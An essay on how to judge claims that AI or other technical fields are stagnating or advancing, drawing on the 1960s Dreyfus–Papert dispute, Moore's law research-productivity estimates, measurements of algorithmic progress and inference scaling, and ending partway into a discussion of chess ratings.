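# How to judge claims of progress and stagnation in AI and other technical fields

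## What a claim of stagnation says, and the dispute over AI in the 1960s

Stagnation in a technical field is a marked and lasting fall in the field's rate of progress. People often claim that a field has stagnated, or the opposite, and base large decisions on these claims, such as whether to fund a line of research, whether to join it, and how seriously to prepare for what it might produce. Anyone who claims that a field has stalled has already decided what counts as progress, how much effort lies behind the results, and what the field is for. Two people who decide any of these differently can disagree about whether the field has stalled, even if they agree on every fact about it.

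In a recent example from artificial intelligence (AI), two expert assessments published five days apart in November 2026 were compatible, although their headlines seemed to conflict. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second assessment came from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, for which a panel of experts reviews the field every five years. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel concluded that scaling, the building of AI with ever more computing power and data, is running into limits because new high-quality data are getting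 scarce and the computing for the leading models costs too much. The panel also found no sign of AI's economic effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. METR looked at the pace of work inside one company, while the panel looked at one way of making progress and at what AI earns, so neither finding is a rate of progress for AI as a whole.

Most current arguments about the pace of AI concern language models. A language model is a computer program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a text will continue, and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. Developers train it in stages, and the first and broadest stage, in which it learns to predict text, is called pretraining. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks,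 which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers.

A benchmark measures progress by scores on tasks that somebody chose, so a judgment of progress still depends on which measurements one thinks matter. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey of the field, scores rose in 2025 across language, reasoning, coding and mathematics, while doubts about the reliability of benchmarks grew. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data on the use of AI inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmark results greatly overstate the length of the tasks that AI can complete in real research work.

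A philosopher and an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had the same disagreement in the 1960s. They had very few numbers, so the judgements behind their arguments are easier to see.

### Simon's forecasts and Dreyfus's case

The dispute began with a claim that AI was advancing rapidly. On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the text as their joint work, *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It concerned programs that search for solutions using heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing an answer. Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules kept it out, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would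 write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs. Simon based his predictions on the programs that already existed and the speed of research, and he warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few" (extracts in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

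Eight years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared these forecasts with what had happened since in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that grew out of a talk at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He conceded that it was too early for a definitive test, since the forecasts had two years left to run. But he reviewed the four areas where he thought the most important work was being done, and believed he saw a recurring pattern of early, dramatic success on simple tasks, or poor work on complex ones, followed by diminishing returns and disenchantment.

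Game playing had the most impressive start. By 1955 Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that played a fair game, and an improved version beat a former champion of Connecticut. Chess programs made less progress. A program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a reduced board of six squares by six. Another, for the IBM 704 computer, played two passable amateur games on a full board in 1957. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon described a more elaborate program in 1958, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus could quote Newell, Shaw and Simon's own judgment that all three programs played mediocre chess of about the same quality, and by his count nine years of work had led only to playing on a bigger board.

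In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon's problem-solving program, the Logic Theorist, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Their General Problem Solver followed two years later and could handle puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. By December 1962 Newell was writing about the difficulty of organising such programs and conceding that most of the problems remained unsolved to some extent. Herbert Gelernter, whose geometry program had also begun well, wrote in 1960 that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. By 1965 machines had still not proved any such theorems.

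A mechanical dictionary existed by 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation research. Dreyfus thought this research mainly produced a deeper knowledge of how complex syntax and meaning are. Programs still could not choose the right word from context. He took his explanation from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had surveyed the field. According to Bar-Hillel, researchers had solved many problems quickly, which convinced many of them that a working system was close, but those were the simplest problems and the few that remained were very hard.

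Pattern recognition had no easy early success. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognise hand-printed letters, but a human programmer usually had to tell them which features to look for. Dreyfus put this area last because he thought that success in the other three presupposed it. It also gave him examples of failed forecasts. In 1957 one forecaster expected a machine within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Bar-Hillel reported other people's estimates of five years, but in 1963 another specialist expected no versatile reading machine in the foreseeable future.

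This case is persuasive largely because Dreyfus judged the researchers by expectations from inside their field, often published ones with dates attached, rather than by a standard of his own, which would have let him find failure anywhere. The researchers could therefore hardly complain that an impatient public had asked for too much too soon.

Dreyfus also answered the defence that the programs were at least moving in the right direction. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited a 1963 anthology of AI papers, had defined progress as displacement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that on this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon. The climber does gain altitude, and for a while every measurement of it will be encouraging, but he cannot climb higher than the tree, and his skill at climbing will not help him build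 a rocket.

Dreyfus concluded that AI faced a gap, rather than a continuum on which each further step takes more effort, as when a body approaches the speed of light. He argued that people have a marginal awareness that guides their attention, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity. Programs for digital computers, he said, leave all this out. He therefore compared AI researchers to the alchemists of his title, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

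A forecast can fail because the forecaster was too optimistic, even if progress has not slowed. If researchers predict a tenfold improvement every decade and achieve a threefold one each time, all their forecasts fail although the rate of progress is constant. To show that progress has slowed, one has to compare at least two periods on the same scale, and Dreyfus came close to doing that only for chess.

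His evidence on theorem proving even counts partly against stagnation. He reports that a program by Hao Wang took under five minutes to prove all 52 of the theorems of which the Logic Theorist had proved 38, and he calls this the greatest achievement in mechanical theorem proving. He uses it as an argument against heuristics, since Wang's program used none. Someone who wants theorems proved would count the rise from 38 to 52 as progress, but someone who wants to know how people reason might see none, because they disagree about what the field is for.

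### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert (1968) answered Dreyfus at length and angrily in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He was an interested party. He did AI research at MIT, where Dreyfus taught philosophy, he worked on robotics, and he included himself in a list of nearby researchers whose work Dreyfus had ignored. In the memo, a draft marked as not for distribution, he calls Dreyfus irresponsible and incompetent, and says that a taxi driver and his own maiden Aunt Agatha hold the same conclusions and express them just as well. He was angry because he regarded the suggestion that Simon had misled the public as close to defamation, and because he thought people praised Dreyfus's papers for their conclusions. A reader should discount his adjectives, but his stake in the dispute doesn't make his questions less valuable.

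Papert began by separating three claims that he found mixed together: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI is stagnating, and that the limit is not far beyond what programs can already do. He considered the claim of stagnation central, and asked how to measure progress, how much progress would refute the claim, and how to weigh work on fundamental or specialised problems against finished programs. He complained that Dreyfus had not tried to address any of these questions.

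Of these, the demand for a refuting result seems to me the hardest to evade.

A claim that a field is stagnating can't be tested until the person making it names a result that would change their mind. Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and an MIT program then beat him, but nobody had agreed beforehand whether such a game would count.

Papert also objected to the age of the evidence. Most of the programs that Dreyfus discussed came from the 1963 anthology, which reported the earliest work on the subject, and Papert thought that this alone might explain the impression of early success and later stagnation. The objection is strong, because editors of an anthology pick successes and can't include work done after it is published. A reader who relies on it will see rapid progress followed by none, whether or not the field has slowed.

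Papert also wrote that the experiments were very small and had taken far less programming than a new programming language does. They ran on the weak machines of the first decade of computing, and Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Poor results are weak evidence of stagnation if little work went into getting them. This reply works better for chess than for translation, on which 16 million dollars had been spent.

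In his reply, Papert compared AI's development to that of aviation. Early in the twentieth century, innovators in aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes. By the 1960s, a metallurgist or a mathematician could make a fundamental contribution to the field without being able to build one. He thought AI was changing in the same way, from programs that demonstrated some intelligence to technical studies meant to find the obstacles. An onlooker who judges each project by the intelligence of the finished machine will mistake this maturing for stagnation.

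The analogy is imperfect because aviation's specialists worked in a field whose aeroplanes already flew, and their results led to faster and larger aeroplanes, which any passenger could notice. A turn to specialised problems is to be expected in a maturing field, but also in one that has lost its way, and alchemists worked on specialised problems too. To tell the two apart, one has to see whether the specialised results eventually improve the field as a whole, or find someone competent to judge whether they could.

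Papert wrote, "There is no stagnation," and held that the performance of machines was enough to demonstrate steady progress. In support, he pointed to the chess program that had beaten Dreyfus, and elsewhere in the memo he noted that Samuel's checkers program had gradually got better. But he gave no series of measurements over time, so his claim of steady progress was no better supported than Dreyfus's claim of stagnation.

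Dreyfus and Papert also disagreed about what machines had already done. Dreyfus mocked the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for hailing a computer's new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. He pointed out that the theorem is elementary and that the proof goes back to Pappus, around 300 AD. Papert replied that the proof came from rules that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, had proposed in 1956, and that people had worked through those rules by hand before anyone had written a program. Gelernter's papers on his geometry program do not mention this proof, and the program had proved harder theorems. If Papert's history is right, Ashby and Dreyfus were both judging a proof that no machine had produced, and Dreyfus had overlooked the theorems that Gelernter's program had proved.

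These objections all rest on Papert's demand that anyone judging the rate of progress distinguish difficulties that cast doubt on a whole conception from those that are a normal part of realising it. He and Dreyfus disagreed about which kind of difficulty search in chess presented. A program that considers every legal sequence of moves and replies through *n* stages has to examine about 30ⁿ sequences in chess, against 7ⁿ in checkers, on Papert's figures for the average number of legal moves. At six stages that makes 729 million sequences against about 118,000. Dreyfus thought that growth of this kind turned a difference of degree into one of kind, because programs would have to discard most moves unexamined, nobody had found rules for doing so safely, and human players seemed to manage it by a sort of awareness that no program had. Papert thought the difference remained one of quantity, and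 that better rules and bigger computers would keep reducing it. Both men would have expected a program to play badly in 1960, so its bad play could not show which of them was right.

### What the dispute left open

A philosopher who reviewed Dreyfus's later book on the subject in The New York Review of Books took a middle position. The reviewer accepted that AI researchers had been sobered to find that they had underestimated human intelligence. But the reviewer argued that they had since begun to build up know-how more cautiously and in more varied ways, and that the old boasts and disappointments were becoming less useful for judging the field's prospects.

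Simon was badly wrong about the timing, and Dreyfus was wrong about how near the boundary lay, at least for chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as Conversable Economist notes, forty years after Simon's address instead of ten. As for theorems, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, unsettled many in the AI industry in November 2026. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #196*, credits the proof to Claude together with Levent Alpoge. These outcomes don't settle whether AI was stagnating in 1965, because a field can stall for ten years and then recover, or advance steadily while its goal is still forty years off.

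Dreyfus judged AI by demonstrations, published papers and missed dates, which Papert thought mislead anyone who does not know what an experiment was for. Progress is still hard to judge from outside the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about METR's report that outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. In the same statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

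The next question is what kind of obstacle the field has met. Dreyfus's curve cannot show this, because people tend to solve the easy problems first, so returns will diminish whether the remaining problems are impossible or merely hard. Papert named some of the factors one would have to examine instead, from absolute limits on computation to shortages of money and talent.

Dreyfus and Papert also disagreed about what a stall would prove. Dreyfus took the stall he saw as evidence that digital computers were the wrong kind of machine for much of intelligence. Papert thought that a handful of small experiments on small machines, even if all had failed, could not support a conclusion about all the computers anyone might build.

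## Stating what is supposed to have slowed

Dreyfus said that AI had stalled and Papert said that it was progressing steadily, but neither said exactly what had or had not slowed. To check a claim about a field's pace, a reader needs to know the quantity, the period, and the comparison, which may be with the field's own past rate, somebody's forecast, or the distance left to a goal. The reader also needs to know whether the claim is about the best result any system achieves (the frontier), the products most people use, or the technology's effect on the economy, because these can move at different speeds.

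Opinion about AI changed much more in 2025 than the facts did, according to a January 2026 review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Early in 2025, the heads of leading AI companies were talking about human-level systems within a few years. Later, a story spread, mainly among journalists and academics, that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had failed and that progress had more or less stopped.

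There was evidence in 2025 for both optimism and pessimism about AI. At the start of the year, some forecasters who were optimistic about AI predicted its scores on various benchmarks, and on average they were right. They also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was about $30 billion. But people in the industry had hoped that reasoning models, once good at mathematics and code, would also become good at messier jobs such as booking a flight, and this didn't happen. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the intellectual work that people do, moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

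So AI's benchmark scores were on schedule compared with the forecasts, and its revenue was well ahead. Measured by distance to the goal, though, AI fell further behind, because the expected wait grew from about six and a half years to nearly eight, even though the systems improved that year. The wait grew because the forecasters revised their estimate of how far away the goal was, which is little evidence of how fast AI was progressing.

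The apparent pace of progress also depends on whether one looks at the best models, cheaper models or use in the economy. Google's cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, came within a point or two of the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro on most tasks, at a quarter of the running cost. People who use the cheap model would have noticed a large advance when it came out, although the best models had not improved. Or suppose that a programming assistant gets 5% more of its tasks right every six months, and that firms will not use it until it gets 80% right. Its use will stay near zero for years and then jump, so anyone who tracks only use will report a long stall and then sudden progress, even though the assistant improved steadily throughout. 80,000 Hours suggested in February 2026 that something like this might explain the renewed excitement about AI that winter.

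Even at the frontier, the choice of quantity can decide the answer. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on a scale that combines many benchmarks, 166 against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It also set a record of 170 in mathematics. On software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, so an observer who cared only about software would have said, correctly, that Astra had not advanced the frontier. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

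### A steady rate that took ever more work

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that by the 2010s, keeping the doubling going took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

People confuse four measures of progress that gave different results in this case. The level, which is the number of transistors on a chip, rose enormously. Its growth rate stayed at one doubling every two years, so the change in the rate was about zero. Research productivity, the progress achieved per researcher, fell by a factor of 18. A claim in 2014 that chips had stalled would therefore have been wrong about both the level and the rate, though progress was getting harder.

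The calculation is short. Economists often treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the growth rate is constant, research productivity has to fall as fast as the number of researchers rises. In the working version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) assumed constant growth of 35% a year, compounded continuously, or a doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. They found that research productivity fell by around 5% a year for crop yields, and at similar rates for the treatment of cancer and heart disease. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

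These results depend on how one measures effort, and nobody has a head count of the people who worked on making chips denser. Bloom and colleagues used the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. They divided it by the average income of men with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

Much of this spending may have had nothing to do with Moore's law. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each firm's spending that matched its semiconductor patents, effort rose 8-fold instead of 18-fold. A broader count gave 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gave 347-fold, but that figure mostly reflects the growth of one young company, which did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. For the industry, then, productivity plausibly fell by about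 5% to 8% a year. It seems clear that productivity fell, but I would not rely on the exact rate.

Early records may also leave out firms that later disappeared, which would make early research effort look too small and its rise too steep. Bloom and colleagues included forgotten firms such as Fairchild to reduce this bias, but acknowledged that some of it could remain.

Another worry is that a field which hires 18 times as many researchers will hire less able ones, or several who do the same work. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing spending by the average income of graduates, so less able researchers count for less if they are paid less. This works only if the income series tracks people of constant ability, and the average graduate may have changed as more people went to college. The paper therefore repeats the calculation with national income per person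 and gets similar results. Duplication is harder to measure, but one can allow for it by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. An 18-fold rise then counts as about 9-fold with a power of three quarters, and as about 4-fold with a power of one half, which the paper regards as extreme. Research productivity still declines under both adjustments, though by less.

I think the choice of what to count as progress is a more serious difficulty than any of these. Bloom and colleagues count each doubling as the same amount of progress, whether it adds a few thousand transistors or a few billion. A short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. If one counts transistors instead, the yearly gain grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and research productivity, measured as the gain per researcher, grew about 165,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues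 concede that their definition is a convenient one, and that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Doublings are probably the better unit for chips, since buyers tend to think in terms of a machine that is twice as good, but that is a judgement about what chips are for.

The rate of progress can hold up for decades while productivity falls, as it did here, so falling productivity is not the same as stagnation. It does mean that the rate depends on effort that keeps growing. How far the rate would fall if effort stopped growing is harder to say. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because effort rose so fast. If so, productivity would fall more slowly in a field that stopped expanding.

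AI companies may be in a similar position. 80,000 Hours points out that if AI now writes 90% of a company's code, this may only be keeping research at its old speed, because the easy improvements have already been made. A report that AI is doing more of the research describes effort, so the rate of progress has to be measured separately.

### Dividing AI's progress between computing power and better methods

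The main input to AI besides people is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about fourfold growth a year for notable models. With compute growing that fast, capabilities could keep improving even if researchers had run out of ideas. Finding out whether they have requires separating the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods.

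Researchers usually measure improvement in methods by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same capability. If reaching a given score took 100 units of compute last year and takes 25 now, methods have become four times as efficient.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this factor with a simple equation:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is a model's capability, on a scale built from many benchmarks, and *F* is its training compute. The number *k* is how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from families of models that a developer had trained by the same recipe at different sizes, so that only compute varied. Three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and their average *k* was 0.168. With this value, *b* could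 be calculated for each frontier model, and it rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so a year of better methods raised capability as much as using six times the compute.

On the same scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year in total. With compute held fixed, better methods would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year, so on the central estimate they accounted for slightly more than half of the progress.

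The result depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a gain of 4 times a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Across the three families, their estimates range from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean that methods had not improved.

Another problem is what *b* contains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to the way economists calculate productivity growth, as the growth that remains after accounting for measured inputs. Anything else that changed ends up in the remainder. In AI, that includes better training data, which can be expensive to produce.

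Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the improvements directly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) had estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of 2. Together, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer used in today's language models, they were worth a factor of 7.9.

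To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated this trend to 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year.

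On this account most of the gain came from two ideas, which became more valuable as companies bought more compute. A steady yearly improvement in "methods" may therefore be largely a by-product of steady growth in spending. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate depends on the baseline architecture. In their example, each transformer in a series is trained with more compute than the last and has a modification that makes it twice as efficient as a plain transformer. The series' efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but does not grow compared with plain transformers, because that ratio is always 2.

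The 2024 paper had concluded from its statistical fits that scale had a negligible effect on the gains. I find the experiments more convincing on this point. In the historical record, compute and methods improved together, so a statistical fit can hardly separate their effects, whereas an experiment can vary one and hold the other fixed. But the experiments were tiny. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions concern models about five orders of magnitude larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result conclusive, which seems too strong.

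The same paper offers another reading, that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and would otherwise have looked for different ones. This matters for any forecast of a stall. If good ideas only help at scale, both sources of progress would slow at once if compute stopped growing, but methods might go on improving if researchers can redirect their search.

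Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute that any model has needed so far to match a capability level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models rather than training them. It includes only openly available models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and subtracts the effect of falling hardware prices.

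| Estimate | What becomes more efficient | Gain per year (range) |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, as Epoch AI lists it | Pretraining | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, compared with an LSTM, as compute grows | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Training of the most capable models | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Ho and colleagues, alternative | Training of the models with the best methods | 9× (3× to 40×) |
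| Epoch AI, best guess of February 2026 | All training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Training of models that catch up with a given level | 60× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model | 3× |

None of these numbers is reliable enough to quote as the rate of algorithmic progress. Ho thinks most published estimates, including his own, were misleading. A gain of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, a model from six years earlier, and he finds that hard to reconcile with how little the designs have changed. He suspects that better data explains much of the gain. Developers can, for example, train a small model on the output of a large one. One early model trained this way kept 97% of the original's abilities with 3% of the training compute. This looks like a huge gain in efficiency only if one leaves out the compute used to train the large model.

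Ho also reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 estimate assumed all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. The evidence supports a gain of several times a year but is much too weak to show whether that gain has recently slowed.

### Longer thinking as an input

Reasoning models added another input, the computation used to answer each question. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They reason better as a result, but they also write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer, and the company pays for this computation every time someone uses the model. People in the field call using more computation per answer "inference scaling".

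In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet model, which he assumed Anthropic had built it from. For each benchmark, he plotted the reasoning model's accuracy against the length of its output and read off how accurate it would have been at the earlier model's output length. He attributed any advantage at that length to better reasoning and the rest of the gain to thinking for longer.

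On a set of hard mathematics problems, better reasoning added 6 percentage points, and chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28. The longer chains therefore accounted for 82% of the gain. They accounted for 63% on a benchmark of science questions and 92% on a mock mathematics competition.

If this is right, part of the progress of 2024 and 2025 will be hard to repeat. Each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the length of the output, so each further gain takes several times as much computation as the last. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but according to 80,000 Hours, the world doesn't have enough chips to increase it to ten minutes or a hundred for ordinary questions. A one-off gain of this kind raises performance permanently, but it speeds up progress only while it lasts. The rate then falls back, even if researchers are as productive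 as before.

Developers could do more reinforcement learning instead, since they pay for training only once. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) argued that this scales surprisingly poorly, and that progress from adding compute would therefore be slower than people expected. He relied on charts OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. A hundred times more thinking raised o1's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to about 80%, but a hundred times more training raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, training would need to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking.

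Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning works largely by making longer reasoning useful, but disputes that the cost of that reasoning will stay high. The cost falls as smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and hardware gets cheaper. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens (fragments of words) to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. By December, a newer one needed about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

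Epoch AI also thinks that the 10,000-fold figure is based on too little evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, which show only a few points. Later reinforcement learning methods may also get more out of the same compute. Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in its own cost figures too. Small models that imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice, and there is probably a size below which a model can't do the work at all.

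Ord also notes, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, that the well-known charts of how long a task AI agents can complete by themselves leave out what the work costs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a larger task naturally takes more computation, just as it takes a person more hours. It attributes a gain to inference scaling only if the AI's cost has risen as a fraction of what a person would charge. This seems right to me, and it means that rising costs alone do not support Ord's argument.

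Ord and Epoch AI mostly answer different questions. Ord asks what it costs to advance the frontier, and Epoch AI asks what it costs to reach a fixed level of ability after someone has already done so. The newest abilities could get more expensive every year while each older one gets cheaper. Ord's percentages come from a single pair of models, so they are better evidence about where one large gain came from than about how fast AI would improve afterwards.

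### A vague claim rewritten

The story that GPT-5 showed AI progress had more or less stopped could be restated as a checkable claim: "Between April 2024 and the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, the best score of any model on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose less than half as fast per year as it had before April 2024." The index is Epoch AI's single score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks. This version specifies the quantity, the period and the comparison, and it concerns the frontier. It also meets Papert's demand for a result that would refute it, since a rise at least half as fast as before would do so. According to Epoch AI's figures, as 80,000 Hours reports them, the best score rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so the claim is false.

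Someone who believed the story might answer that longer thinking produced the rise. That is a different claim and should be stated separately: "Over the same period, the best score a model could achieve for ten cents a question rose less than half as fast per year as before." The index does not account for price, so its rise cannot refute this claim. Testing it would require running the old and new models again under the same spending limit.

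## What outside observers can and cannot see

Most people who say that a field has stalled or is advancing rapidly do not work in it. They rely on surface observations such as demonstrations, products, missed deadlines and headline scores. Papert thought that such observations had misled Dreyfus. Papert's examples are useful because Dreyfus often had the facts right but explained them incorrectly.

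### A slow arm, late print readers and buggy programs

Researchers at MIT had linked a computer to an electronic eye and a mechanical arm. Dreyfus observed that the machine took minutes to pick up a block and that a more flexible arm would need even longer calculations. He thought the prospects were poor for any machine that had to act in real time, such as one that played ping-pong.

According to Papert, the delay came from the machine's electronic eye. A television camera scans a whole scene in a fixed order, but the researchers had chosen an image dissector, which a program can point at any spot it needs. This made programs easy to write and change, which mattered while they were trying out many of them, but it was slow under some conditions. With slightly different equipment, the machine would have needed a fraction of a second. The time did fall by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's paper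 was in press, and Papert warned against drawing conclusions from that either. The experimenters were watching how many milliseconds each algorithm took to analyse an image, which no visitor would notice.

Dreyfus also compared machines that read print with the moon project. He wrote that ten years earlier a flight to the moon was science fiction and a print reader was expected soon, yet by 1965 the moon project was well under way and no versatile reader seemed close. Papert replied, without giving a source, that the moon project had 10,000 times the research budget. A print reader also had to cost less per word than a human transcriber, whereas nobody expected a moon rocket to be cheaper than an alternative. As computing got cheaper, print readers became worth building, and several dozen kinds were on sale by 1968. Papert was right about print, but specialists at that time still had no satisfactory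 way to read joined handwriting, and cheaper computers alone would not have given them one.

His third example is bugs, errors in a program's code that can make a sound method perform badly. Two years before the chess program lost to a ten-year-old in 1960, its makers wrote that it was "not yet fully debugged" and that they could say little about how it behaved, a warning Dreyfus himself quoted. Papert thought the early programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs. He thought Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT, which beat Dreyfus, was perhaps the first that programmers had debugged well enough for anyone to see how good its method was.

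This explanation is weaker than the one about the arm. Papert inferred the bugs from the small number of games, and the success of a different program does not show that the earlier ones would have played well with their bugs fixed. Anyone can blame bugs for a bad result, even when they aren't the cause. For the arm, Papert named the part responsible and predicted what would happen if someone replaced it. An outsider without technical training can ask a researcher who offers an excuse to do the same.

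Some of Dreyfus's errors came from imagining only one way to do a job. He complained that computers take too long to search long lists, as if a machine had to read a telephone directory from the first entry to find a name. If the directory is in alphabetical order, the machine can open it in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat with the other half. This finds any one of a million names in about 20 steps, instead of half a million on average. Dreyfus was right that the obvious method is slow, but that is little evidence of what computers can do when a better method exists.

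### The chess record

Papert arranged the 1967 game in which Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack, beat Dreyfus. The game is poor evidence of the program's strength. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, but *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), with annotations by a chess coach, considers him a beginner. The defeat in 1960 and the victory in 1967 were single games against weak players.

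Tournament ratings are much better evidence, because they summarise many games against opponents of known strength. In the usual system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player 400 points weaker can therefore expect about 9 points from 100 games.

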